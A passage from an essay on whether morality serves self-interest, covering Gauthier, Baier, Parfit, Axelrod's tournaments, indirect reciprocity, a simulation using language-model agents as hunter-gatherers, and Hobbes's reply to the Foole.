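The car sale shows how the sacrifices can be useful. Suppose that everyone in a large country, once in her life, sells a car with a hidden fault and buys another faulty car from a stranger. Telling the buyer about the fault costs the seller 1,500 dollars. A buyer who doesn't know about it overpays by that amount and loses another 1,000 dollars when the car breaks down on a motorway. If all sellers disclose the fault, each person gives up 1,500 dollars as a seller and saves 2,500 as a buyer, so she is 1,000 dollars better off than if everyone had kept quiet.

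This differs from the familiar point that honesty means giving something up now for a return later. Unlike the village dealer, whose customers come back, the woman who is about to move abroad gets nothing for telling the truth. The stranger who sells her a car has never heard of her, so her honesty has no effect on his. She never recovers the 1,500 dollars she loses by being honest, and the 2,500 she gains comes from his honesty, which would have benefited her just as much if she had cheated. Gauthier discusses truth-telling in the same way. His thesis requires that each person lose less by telling the truth when it brings her no return than she gains when others tell her the truth with no return to themselves.

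Each person would do even better under the same rules with an exemption for herself. In the example, she would be 2,500 dollars ahead instead of 1,000. But nobody else has any reason to grant her the exemption.

Gauthier admitted that "advantageous for everyone" is a very strong condition, and that perhaps no system people could generally adopt would meet it. For example, a mechanic who sells forty used cars in his life, and can easily hear a bad gearbox himself, will lose money under a rule that sellers must disclose faults. Parfit gives a similar example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nearly everyone gains if people help strangers in distress, but the rich and powerful may not, because they have bodyguards and personal attendants. Real moral rules probably benefit most people but not all, and those who don't benefit have no self-interested reason even to want the rules.

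### The disarmament pact

Gauthier's main example is an arms race between two nations, A and B. Both have the latest weapons, and both governments know that a full-scale war would be a disaster. They would rather both disarm than both go on arming, since disarming together would keep the balance of power and make war less likely. So they sign a disarmament pact. Each signs because it wants the other to disarm, not because it expects to benefit from giving up its own weapons.

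The table ranks the four possible outcomes for each nation from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| | B adheres | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A adheres** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A violates** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Gauthier assumes that both nations consider mutual violation no better or worse than having no pact. They rank the outcomes in the same order as the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

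Whether it is prudent to break the pact depends on whether the other side can see the violation. Suppose first that all violations are visible and that both nations are keeping the pact. If A starts to rearm, it moves from its second-best outcome to its best. But B now has its worst outcome, and can improve on it by rearming too. Once B does so, both have their third-best outcome, and neither can do better by disarming alone. A's government can foresee all this, so it keeps the pact out of ordinary prudence.

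Now suppose A can hide its weapons so well that B will never find out. B's decision then can't depend on what A does. If B keeps the pact, A gets its best outcome by violating and its second-best by adhering. If B violates, A gets its third-best by violating and its worst by adhering. Either way, A does better by violating, and so does B. Prudent nations will therefore "adhere openly and violate secretly", as Gauthier puts it. Both end up with their third-best outcome, although they could have reached their second-best if they could rely on each other to disarm even when a violation would go undetected.

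For the strict pact to be like a moral system in Gauthier's sense, both nations must also do better by keeping it than by signing a weaker pact, under which each disarms only where the other can check. That is plausible, because each may lose more from the other's hidden missiles than it gains from its own. But prudent nations gain nothing by signing the strict pact instead of the weaker one, since they will keep only the parts that the other side can check.

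The obvious remedy is inspection. Even a government that would cheat if it could has a reason to open its sites to inspectors if the other side does the same, because both will then keep the pact. Gauthier expects A and B to try this, but points out that some violations may remain undetectable. In those cases, both lose something by being prudent.

Parfit doubts that real arms races fit this pattern. A government may be able to develop a weapon in secret, but building and deploying it in secret is much harder. Governments also make such decisions repeatedly, so one government's choice this year may affect the other's choice next year. These are good reasons not to treat the pact as a description of the Cold War, but they don't affect Gauthier's argument, because he only needed to show that a system of rules could have both features in his thesis.

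### From "we should be moral" to "I should be moral"

On Gauthier's account, an honest person loses by being honest even among honest people, not just among cheats. In the car example, she ends up 1,000 dollars ahead if she and everyone else disclose the fault, but 2,500 dollars ahead if she alone hides it. Everyone does better if all are moral than if all are prudent, yet each person does better by being prudent whatever the rest do. These two claims are consistent because the benefits each person gets from a moral system come from other people's sacrifices, not her own.

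Kurt Baier had come close to this view in *The Moral Point of View* (1958). For Baier, being moral means following rules designed to overrule self-interest whenever it is in everyone's interest that everyone set it aside. He thought this explained why we should be moral. Gauthier replied that this is a good answer if the question is "Why should we all be moral?", because everyone has a selfish reason to prefer a world in which all are moral. But "Why should we be moral?" can also mean each person asking "Why should I be moral?" Baier's answer would work here only if everyone else were going to make the same choice as she does. Since they aren't, she should not be moral if she considers only her own advantage.

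SIUE's *Baier*, a set of university course notes, presents Baier's argument as a choice between two worlds. In one, people follow self-interest, and life becomes the war of everyone against everyone that Hobbes described. In the other, people follow morality. A self-interested person would choose the moral world, but the notes point out that she would do best in a moral world where she is the only clever scoundrel. Baier could reply that the choice is between rules that apply to everyone without exception, which excludes this third world. That restriction would be fair if the self-interested person were voting on a constitution. But when she is selling her car, she is choosing only what she herself will do, and nothing stops her from being the exception.

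Gauthier concluded that anyone who needs a non-moral reason to be moral can't have one. He said it would be very strange if considerations of advantage alone could justify accepting a real disadvantage. He later came to think that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would be more advantageous. His reason, as Parfit (2001) summarises it, was that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is expected to be best for us.

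His argument against Baier would be weaker if there were non-moral reasons other than advantage. Baier argued elsewhere that reason alone requires us to put moral reasons above self-interested ones, although Brown (1986), in *Overriding Reasons and Reasons to be Moral*, thinks this argument fails. The National Humanities Center's *The Rational and the Moral Order* describes a later book in which Baier denied that rationality is necessarily connected with self-interest. If he was right, the seller may have good reason to tell the buyer about the gearbox even though it will cost her 1,500 dollars.

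### Three degrees of trustworthiness

Gauthier thinks merely prudent people would need only one more trait to get the benefits of secret disarmament, a limited kind of trustworthiness. A person who is "prudent but trustworthy" accepts that if she agrees to do something, and agreeing is to her advantage, she ought to do it even if doing it is not to her advantage when the time comes.

Gauthier distinguishes agreeing to do something from saying that one will do it. A swindler often finds it advantageous to say that he will pay. Agreeing to pay is advantageous only if saying so and then paying would leave him better off than never having said it. The disarmament pact meets this condition, because each nation gets its second-best outcome if both sign and disarm, even in secret, and its third-best if there is no pact. Signing and then cheating would be better still for A, though a prudent but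 trustworthy government ignores this once it has signed.

Gauthier then changes the example. Both nations have been keeping the pact when A's scientists tell their government that they have invented a missile defence. It would make A invulnerable to any weapon B has or could get, and A could install it secretly. With this defence and the arms it would keep by breaking the pact, A could dominate B. A now ranks mutual violation second and mutual adherence third, reversing their earlier order, while B's ranking stays the same. If A's government had foreseen this, it would never have signed, or would have signed only a short-term pact.

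A prudent but trustworthy government has no reason to keep the pact in this situation, because it honours agreements only as long as it considers them advantageous. Keeping the pact now would require a larger sacrifice than any mutually advantageous agreement could. Gauthier calls a person or nation that would make this sacrifice simply "trustworthy", because they gave their word expecting to benefit and keep it even though the benefit hasn't come. Their trustworthiness may still have limits, since they need not keep a promise that demands too great a sacrifice.

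| | B can detect violations | B can't detect violations | A has the secret missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prudent** | keeps the pact | breaks it | breaks it |
| **Prudent but trustworthy** | keeps the pact | keeps it | breaks it |
| **Trustworthy** | keeps the pact | keeps it | keeps it |

Though a trustworthy nation may lose here, Gauthier thinks that trustworthy people can probably make some useful agreements that others can't. Suppose two farmers in their last season before retirement agree that whoever has the better harvest will give the other part of it. Both expect to gain, because each fears ruin more than he wants a surplus. By autumn one of them has a full barn, and keeping the agreement would leave him worse off. If he is only prudent, he will back out, and his neighbour would have had no reason to sign in spring if he knew this. Two trustworthy farmers who know each other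 well can get the protection that both want.

Whether being trustworthy benefits people therefore depends on how often they make agreements of this kind and how much they lose from the bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism describes the risk for an egoist who adopts another morality because she expects to benefit from it. If that morality later requires a sacrifice for which nothing can compensate her, she can no longer refuse on the ground that it is against her interests. The entry suggests that she would be safer remaining an egoist and cooperating in most cases.

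According to Gauthier, Baier's account of morality requires people to be fully trustworthy. Baier admitted that a person might do better from enlightened self-interest than from morality, so his rules can only be ones from which everyone may *expect* to benefit at the start. Gauthier thinks common opinion agrees with Baier, since we don't usually admire someone who stops keeping his word once an agreement puts him at a disadvantage. He therefore accepts a weaker version of his original thesis, in which a moral system may turn out badly for some of the people who follow it, as long as they could all expect to gain from it beforehand.

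He also admits that such a system may take no account of fairness. Suppose that a landowner with a full barn keeps shooting at hungry neighbours who raid it. They make a pact. The neighbours will never steal from him, even on nights when no guard is awake, and he will give each family a sack of grain every year. If everyone is better off than during the fighting, and would be worse off if people stole whenever it was safe, the pact fits Gauthier's thesis. It would also fit if the landowner gave each family ten sacks, because the thesis requires that everyone gain something but doesn't specify how much. Gauthier thinks a moral person won't pursue her own well-being by means that deny equal well-being to others. A person who is merely prudent but trustworthy has no such concern and accepts limits on what she may do only when she expects to benefit from them.

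### Can a theory of self-interest defeat itself?

Two prudent nations both end up worse off because each acts prudently. This might suggest that something is wrong with rational egoism. Parfit, who called it the Self-interest Theory, examined this objection at length.

Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone in some group successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives her less well than if no one had followed it. The Self-interest Theory is self-defeating in this sense in every Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither player has miscalculated. A person can't make her own life go worse by successfully doing what is best for her, so the harm to each person comes from what the others do.

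Parfit thinks that we rarely know we are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with one other person, because people who deal with each other usually do so again. Dilemmas with many people are extremely common. When fishermen have overfished a sea, each does better by catching as much as he can, but all do worse if they all try. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time, but may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, which adds up to more than half an hour. If everyone drives, everyone gets to work later than if they had all gone by bus. These dilemmas can arise even when everyone can see what the others do, because in a large enough group one person's choice has hardly any effect on what most of the others do.

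A government can resolve such dilemmas by making the selfish choice impossible, for instance by destroying nets, or by making it unprofitable with fines. But nobody can easily catch and fine every passer-by who ignores a stranger in trouble. Getting a law passed is also often a many-person dilemma, since each person benefits from the law whether or not she campaigned for it. Parfit concludes that we often need people with moral motives. He discusses trustworthiness, reluctance to profit from other people's efforts without contributing, refusal to act in ways that one couldn't rationally want everyone to act, and enough concern for others.

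Trustworthiness can work much as it does in Gauthier's pact. Each fisherman promises to limit his catch on condition that all the others promise too. If he knows they are all trustworthy, he has a selfish reason to join, because the agreement won't take effect without him. This might work for six boats on a lake. With thousands of people it will be hard to get everyone to agree, and if the agreement can take effect without everyone, each person does better to stay out. Parfit thinks that a reluctance to take advantage of others' efforts can then lead people to do their share, provided they are confident that enough others will do theirs.

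A moral motive such as shame at overfishing sometimes removes the conflict between a fisherman's own interests and limiting his catch. In other cases, limiting it is still worse for him, but he does it anyway. Anyone who accepts the Self-interest Theory has to call him irrational, although everyone is better off if they are all irrational in this way.

Parfit imagines an argument between a moral group and a self-interested group who face the same dilemmas. The moral group say that they are better off, even in self-interested terms. The self-interested group answer that each moral person is still failing to do what would be best for her, and is simply lucky to live among people who make the same mistake. Parfit thinks both groups are partly right, because each moral person could do better for herself by acting differently, but each is better off than she would be if they were all self-interested.

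In Parfit's view, this doesn't refute the Self-interest Theory. Although the theory applies to everyone, it is about what each individual has reason to do, and is not a code for people to adopt together. If we were choosing what schools should teach, we would have a self-interested reason to choose some version of morality. So the woman with the failing gearbox can consistently vote for schools to teach honesty and hope the lessons work on everyone else, while not mentioning the fault in her own car.

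A moral theory can't use this defence so easily, because on most views morality is about how we should all act. Parfit argues that when everyone follows ordinary morality, the result is sometimes worse for everyone by that morality's own standards. Suppose two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. Under ordinary morality, parents should put their own children first. If both do so, one child from each family survives, but three from each would have survived if both had saved the other's children. Parfit thinks we should revise ordinary morality so that, in such cases, we would all ideally do what is better for everyone's children. He accepts, though, that parents who love their children may find this impossible in such an extreme case, and that it would be worse on the whole if they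 loved them less.

Not everyone accepts that a moral theory must pass Parfit's test. The working paper *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) argues that morality itself is sometimes self-defeating in his sense. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, goes further and argues that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory of what people ought to do. He imagines someone who presents a plan to the members of a new utopian community, then learns that they would all do far better under a rival's plan. She replies that she never denied this and claimed only that each of them ought to follow her own plan. Her listeners are unimpressed, but Fullhart thinks that a theory like hers can be consistent, guide people's choices and serve as a basis for criticising them. If he is right, the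 two parents' loss of four more children is terrible, but it doesn't by itself show that they were wrong about their duty.

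## When does keeping the rules pay, and how could moral systems arise?

Nothing the car seller does in her last week at home will change how anyone treats her later, and nation B will never find A's hidden missiles, so the seller and nation A only lose by keeping the rules. In most dealings, though, people meet the same neighbours again, hear gossip about strangers and can refuse to deal with a cheat, so someone who loses by keeping a rule in one encounter may still gain from it over time.

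### Meeting again

Suppose the seller and the buyer now trade by post every month, and after each exchange there is the same chance, w, of another one. In each round, as before, they get 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and his victim gets 0. The buyer sends real money until he first receives junk. After that he always sends worthless paper.

If the seller is always honest, she can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). If she cheats at once, she gets 5, and then 1 in every later round, because the best she can do against someone who always cheats is to cheat as well. That adds up to 5 + w/(1 − w). Honesty is at least as good for her when

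3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another round is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to her and cheating is worth 14. If the chance is 0.2, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25.

The seller only has to be prudent for this to work. She doesn't need to care about the buyer or accept any principle. But both traders must be unsure when their dealings will end. If they know that they will trade exactly ten times, neither can retaliate after the tenth round, so both will cheat in it. Cheating in the ninth round then can't change what happens in the tenth, so they will cheat in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Two purely prudent traders who were certain of each other's prudence would therefore never start to cooperate.

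### Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is harsh, since one bad parcel ends the relationship. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better policies by holding a competition between computer programs that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) reports that he received 14 entries. Each program played every other in a game of 200 rounds, and according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Axelrod ran the contest five times to make the scores more reliable.

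Tit for Tat, entered by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. The second contest had 63 programs, whose designers could learn from the first, and Tit for Tat won again.

Tit for Tat can't outscore its partner in any single game, because it defects only in response to a defection. It won because it and its partners often each earned 3 points a round, while more aggressive programs reduced each other's scores to 1. People concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates when its partner defects, forgives afterwards, and is simple enough for others to understand.

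Because Tit for Tat forgives, an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is at least as good as alternating only if the chance of another round is two-thirds or more, a higher chance than permanent retaliation requires. Tit for Tat also handles accidents badly. If a parcel between two Tit for Tat players goes missing and looks like a defection, they will take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that a slightly more generous strategy, which overlooks occasional mistakes, does even better.

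How well a strategy does also depends on its competitors. Suppose Tit for Tat and a program that always defects each play 200 rounds against nine programs that always cooperate, and also play each other. The defector scores 9,204 and Tit for Tat 5,599. So Axelrod's results show that reciprocity can do very well among strategies that retaliate, but not that it is the best policy everywhere. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a reproduction that runs the original Fortran code of all 63 entries, so researchers can check that tournament without guessing how the programs worked. Nobody can now fully replicate the first tournament.

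### What else retaliation can enforce

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If either the buyer or the seller always cheats, the other can do no better than to cheat too. Two traders who start out cheating each other can therefore keep doing so forever, with each acting prudently, however likely they are to meet again.

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only his own behaviour. The general result about equilibria is the folk theorem. If the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more, on average, than he could secure if the others tried to minimise his payoff. In this game a player can always secure 1 a round by cheating.

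That allows very unfair arrangements. Suppose the seller sends sound goods one month and junk the next, while the buyer sends real money every month. The seller averages 4 a round and the buyer 1.5. If he ever sends worthless paper, she will send only junk from then on, and he will get 1 a round. As long as the chance of another round is above about 0.85, he does best to keep sending real money.

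The same kind of threat can sustain a rule that nobody likes. If villagers shun anyone who trades with a despised family, and anyone who doesn't join in the shunning, each villager may have a prudent reason to comply even if they would all prefer to drop the rule. Retaliation also helps members of a price-fixing ring keep their agreement. Repeated interaction can explain why people keep a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good, or even that it benefits them.

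### Reputation

Direct retaliation works between people who meet often and remember what happened. In a town of 50,000, a cheat can find a new victim, but that victim may have heard about her. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when people help those who have helped others and refuse to help those who haven't. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that concern for reputation can lead people to cooperate even with someone they are unlikely to meet again. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* isolates this effect with a model in which nobody meets the same partner twice, so direct retaliation is impossible.

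The earlier figures for used cars show how good the gossip has to be. Disclosing a fault costs the seller 1,500 dollars and saves the buyer 2,500. Suppose people in a large town regularly buy and sell faulty cars, always with strangers, and every seller discloses the fault unless she knows that the buyer has hidden one. Let q be the chance that the seller knows the buyer's record. As before, an honest person ends up 1,000 dollars ahead each time she both buys and sells a car. A cheat gives up nothing when she sells, but sellers disclose faults to her only when they don't know her record, so she gains 2,500 × (1 − q) dollars on average.

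If sellers know a buyer's record half the time, the cheat averages 1,250 dollars and does better than the honest person. If they know it 70 per cent of the time, she averages 750 and does worse. The two do equally well when q is 0.6, which is 1,500 divided by 2,500. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak stated the general condition in 2006: indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the chance of knowing someone's record is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. The same condition follows from the payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* if one compares the benefit minus the cost with the benefit multiplied by (1 − q). A little gossip can therefore sustain favours that cost little and do a lot of good. If giving directions costs a passer-by the equivalent of one dollar and saves a lost driver fifty, a 3 per cent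 chance of knowing someone's record is enough.

People also have to judge each other's records sensibly. Nowak and Karl Sigmund first studied a rule called image scoring, under which people judge someone only by whether that person helped or refused last time. If Anna refuses to help a known cheat, an onlooker using this rule will count the refusal against her and may then refuse to help her. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later models found cooperation under image scoring to be unstable once people sometimes fail to help by mistake. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched systematically for rules under which cooperation survives such errors and found eight, now called the "leading eight". Under all of them, a person in good standing can refuse to help a cheat without losing that standing, and a cheat can regain good standing by helping someone who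 deserves it.

A norm of this kind combines a rule for how to treat people with a rule for judging how they have treated others. This looks much like a moral code, with blame, justified punishment and forgiveness. It suggests how a community could develop a morality in the descriptive sense, a code its members actually follow. But a person who follows the norm only to protect her reputation still has no moral system of her own.

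### Choosing partners, and Alexander's account

Refusing to deal with someone is often easier than punishing them. *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) argued that the human sense of fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. Suppose a woman owns a fishing boat and needs one crewman. If she keeps nine-tenths of the catch, he will move to a boat whose owner offers more, and if she gives him nine-tenths, she would do better to find someone else. When there are plenty of boats and sailors, and owning a boat gives no special advantage, competition pushes the shares towards an equal split for equal work. People who are content with fair shares will find good partners and keep them.

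Partner choice can explain fairness that retaliation alone doesn't. The folk theorem allows the arrangement in which the buyer gets junk every other month, but a buyer who can switch to another seller has no reason to tolerate it. However, the terms he can get depend on his alternatives. If one family owns the only boat on the island, it can keep most of the catch and still find a crew. Partner choice therefore explains fairness well between people who need each other about equally, but less well towards people with nowhere else to go.

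Baumard, André and Sperber also wanted to explain why people are honest at heart rather than merely calculating. Someone who weighs the risk of exposure each time will sometimes get it wrong, and one mistake can drive away many future partners. A person who cares about fairness avoids such mistakes and doesn't have to keep up a pretence, so being honest may be the most efficient way to get a reputation for honesty. Like Hume's warning that knaves overreach themselves, this argument doesn't rule out that a very good judge of risk could do better by cheating now and then.

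Richard Alexander, an American zoologist, had offered a broader and less flattering account in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He held that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. People's interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and a generous act can benefit the giver through the good opinion of onlookers or the success of a group she depends on. Alexander thought that the main threat to human groups had long been other human groups, and that people therefore cooperated within a group largely to compete with outsiders.

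On this view, a moral code that forbids theft from a neighbour but praises theft from a foreigner would not be surprising. Alexander also expected people to become skilled at seeming more generous than they are, and at persuading others to make sacrifices that benefit the persuader. His account therefore covers moral talk as well as conduct, including the talk of someone who votes for schools to teach honesty but hides the fault in her own car. This breadth is also a weakness, because if a kind act counts as an investment in reputation, and a kind act that nobody sees counts as a by-product of habits formed for the sake of reputation, it is hard to say what conduct would count against the theory.

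*The Evolution of Autonomy* uses game theory to argue that humans came to cooperate in large groups of unrelated people because they became autonomous, in Rousseau's and Kant's sense of obeying a law that one has prescribed to oneself. Moral systems would then help explain human cooperation, whereas Alexander treats them as a product of reciprocity.

### A tournament of moral rules

Axelrod's programs used different strategies, but they all had the same goal, a high score. In two later projects, agents with different values competed against each other.

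Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024) compared 31 rules for judging the outcomes of a game. They describe their manuscript, *Morality*, as preliminary and incomplete. Five of the rules are basic. A selfish agent looks at its own payoff, an empathetic agent at the other player's, and a utilitarian at the average of the two. A "maxi-min" agent looks at the lower of the two payoffs. A "deontological" agent, loosely modelled on Kant, asks what would happen if both players did what it is about to do. The other 26 rules combine two or more of these. An agent with a combined rule chooses which standard to apply as well as what to do, an idea from earlier work by Gouri Suresh and Studtmann.

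The researchers paired every rule with every other rule, and with itself, in 100,000 randomly generated games. Each game had two players with two options each and treated both players alike, but the payoffs varied, so only some games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The researchers worked out which outcome each pair of agents would settle into, given what each agent cared about, and recorded both agents' payoffs.

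When both players followed the same rule, a combination of utilitarianism and deontology did best, with 94.5 per cent of the highest possible payoff. Utilitarianism and deontology each got 72.7 per cent on their own, and selfishness got 60.5 per cent. But no rule outscored selfishness when the two played each other. When a deontological agent played a selfish one, the deontological agent averaged 33.3 points and the selfish agent averaged 50.

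Moral rules could still survive alongside selfishness, because selfish agents do badly against each other. Suppose a population contains selfish and deontological agents who meet at random. A deontological agent averages about 33.3 points whichever type it meets. A selfish agent gets 50 points against a deontological agent but averages only 27.8 against another selfish one. If a quarter of the population is deontological, selfish agents also average about 33.3 points overall, so neither type gains by switching and the mixture is stable. Eight of the rules could persist alongside selfishness in this way, and all eight included deontology. The most successful combined deontology with selfishness and made up 60 per cent of the population when the mixture was stable.

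This result depends heavily on the choice of games. Four random payoffs have 24 equally likely orders, and only two of these make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Many of the other games reward agents who can settle on the same good option, which a deontological agent does reliably. If every game were a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the deontological agent would cooperate every time, do worse against selfish agents than they do against each other, and die out. Studtmann and colleagues chose a uniform distribution of payoffs because they had no information about which games people face, and they plan to try other distributions.

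It is also doubtful whether the most successful rule is a moral system, because an agent that can apply or ignore a principle depending on the game doesn't seem to regard it as binding.

### A simulated band of hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, replaced fixed rules with language models, AI systems that read and write text. The study appeared in the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 conference proceedings as *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made every character's decisions in a small prehistoric world. The characters could gather plants, hunt, talk, share health points, rob, fight and have children. Hunting brought more food than gathering but was dangerous, and it worked better in groups.

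Each run began with two characters of each of four types, and children inherited their parent's type. Universal characters helped everyone and harmed nobody, even those who exploited them. Reciprocal characters helped those who treated others in the same way. Kin-focused characters cared only about their families. Selfish characters had children but gave them no care. A type survived a run if any of its members were alive after 80 steps.

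| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over 20 runs, the universal type survived 12 times, the reciprocal type 10, the kin-focused type 8 and the selfish type 4. When food was plentiful, kin-focused characters took the help that universal characters gave everyone and put what they saved into their own children. When food was scarce, reciprocal characters hunted together and kept free-riders out, while selfish ones sometimes killed each other as competitors. When nobody could see anyone else's type, reciprocal characters sometimes mistook friends for cheats, which universal characters avoided because they never had to decide whom to help.

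Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting, but their survival counts support a weaker claim. With plentiful food, selfish characters survived as often as reciprocal ones. In the two settings where reciprocal characters did best, they survived in three runs and universal characters in two, so a different result in a single run would have made them equal. *Why Are We Moral?* also claims that universal characters lead when judging others takes more effort, and counts the setting with less time to talk as an example, although reciprocal characters survived more often there.

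The definition of selfishness matters even more. Newborn characters start with 3 health points, against 20 for the founders, and usually need a parent to feed them. Selfish parents don't feed their children, so the selfish type might die out even if its members dealt honestly with everyone else. Selfish characters also rob people, and they hunt together less than the other types do, even though hunting together is in their interest. The simulation didn't include a prudent egoist who joined every hunt and cheated only in secret, which would be much harder to outcompete.

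The researchers tested the simulation's robustness by repeating the plentiful-food setting with two other language models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and the kin-focused type again did best. Another model, GPT-5, could identify a character's type from its behaviour about 89 per cent of the time. Rewording the instructions made little difference to this accuracy, but removing the characters' long-term memory lowered it to 78 per cent. These tests are good evidence that the characters behaved as instructed, but weaker evidence for the differences between settings, because the researchers reported repeat runs with other models only for the plentiful-food setting.

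### Spreading, benefiting and being good

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their findings support the general claim that morality benefits humans. This conflates three claims: that moral dispositions spread, that they benefit the people who have them, and that they are morally good.

A disposition can spread without benefiting its holder. In one run, a kin-focused parent kept giving health points to its children until it could not recover, yet its type was the most successful in that setting. Biologists explain such cases by kin selection, in which a tendency to help relatives can spread if the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain is less than their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Such help spreads the helper's genes but may make her own life worse. Dispositions that benefit their holders can also become rarer. For example, a love of solitary study that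 makes people happy but leaves them with fewer children will become rarer unless others learn it from them.

A disposition can also be common without scoring higher than its rivals. In the stable mixture, 60 per cent of agents combine deontology with selfishness and the rest are purely selfish. Both types average about 37 points, and the mixture is stable only because their averages are equal. Both do better than they would in a population where everyone is selfish, but a selfish agent in the mixture would gain nothing by becoming moral.

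Whether a disposition is morally good is a separate question. Loyalty only to one's own group may help the group flourish and each member prosper, and still lead them to massacre their neighbours. Studtmann and colleagues consider whether a correct moral rule must be able to survive among selfish agents, but leave the question open. If it must, their tournament favours a rule whose followers sometimes exploit others over one whose followers never do. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt the requirement. Showing that kindness evolved because it benefited our ancestors wouldn't show that it is worthless or insincere. A mother may love her child because such love helped genes to spread, and still care about the child for the child's own sake.

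### Last rounds, secrets and weak victims

Repetition, reputation and partner choice make honesty advantageous only when other people can respond to dishonesty, which they can't do after the last round. A village car dealer who has been honest for thirty years becomes less likely to sell to the same customer again as she nears retirement, so her usual reason for honesty weakens. But if she hopes to sell the business, its good name is worth money to her, and if her daughter will run it, the daughter will inherit her reputation. The woman who is moving abroad has no such stake in her reputation.

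Cheating can be unprofitable even if it often goes unnoticed. Suppose the buyer who retaliates permanently notices a cheat only some of the time. With the payoffs above, a single cheat is unprofitable if the chance that he notices is greater than (1 − w)/w. When the chance of another round is 0.9, this threshold is one in nine, so even a small risk of discovery can deter someone who has a long relationship to lose. When the chance of another round is only 0.5, the buyer would have to notice every time. But the calculation assumes that every cheat carries the same risk. A clever trader will be honest when the buyer is likely to check and cheat when the buyer can't, just as prudent nations keep a disarmament pact openly and break it secretly. Gossip can't punish a fault that nobody can trace either, because the fault never enters the seller's record.

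Cheats are also harder to punish in large groups. If one of a thousand fishermen takes too much, the rest can retaliate by overfishing too, but that hurts the honest fishermen along with him. To punish only him, they would have to do something like refuse to buy his fish, and each would rather leave the trouble and expense to someone else.

Finally, some victims have no cooperation to withhold from those who harm them. A farmer gains nothing from the goodwill of people who will be born in 200 years, and a pig can't leave for another farm if it is treated badly. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks our humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice exists only because it is useful between people who have to reckon with one another.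 Many readers find this conclusion shocking, but we should expect it if justice rests entirely on mutual advantage.

Onlookers can sometimes protect the weak. If people refuse to trade with anyone who beats his servants' children, a master who beats them loses business. But this happens only where the community already thinks worse of people for such beatings. A norm that didn't protect the children could keep the adults trading honestly with one another just as well.

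## Is it rational to keep a rule when breaking it would pay?

A person who can cheat without anyone finding out need not fear retaliation or gossip, so cheating seems prudent. Some philosophers have argued, without appealing to God, conscience or concern for the victim, that it can be rational for her to keep her word even then. Most of them are answering a character Thomas Hobbes invented in *Leviathan* (1651).

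### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, an agreement that at least one side has yet to carry out. An objector he calls the Foole says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called "unjust". But he argues that each person has to look after his own survival and comfort, so it can't be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. His case is strongest when the person who breaks the covenant gains so much that he no longer has to fear other people's blame or power. For example, if the heir to a kingdom kills his father and takes the throne, people may call it unjust, but the Foole sees nothing unreasonable in it.

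Hobbes couldn't simply dismiss this argument, because its main premise is his own view that people act for their own benefit. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* (2010) suggests that the Foole may be a straw man, but one who closely resembles Hobbes.

Hobbes replies that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee. If a man does something that is likely to destroy him, a lucky accident doesn't make it wise. Hobbes argues that breaking covenants is likely to destroy a man. Without a government, nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies, and allies have no use for someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. They would take him in or let him stay only by mistake, and he can't sensibly stake his life on that. Rebels can't reasonably expect to win the throne, and one who does win it teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

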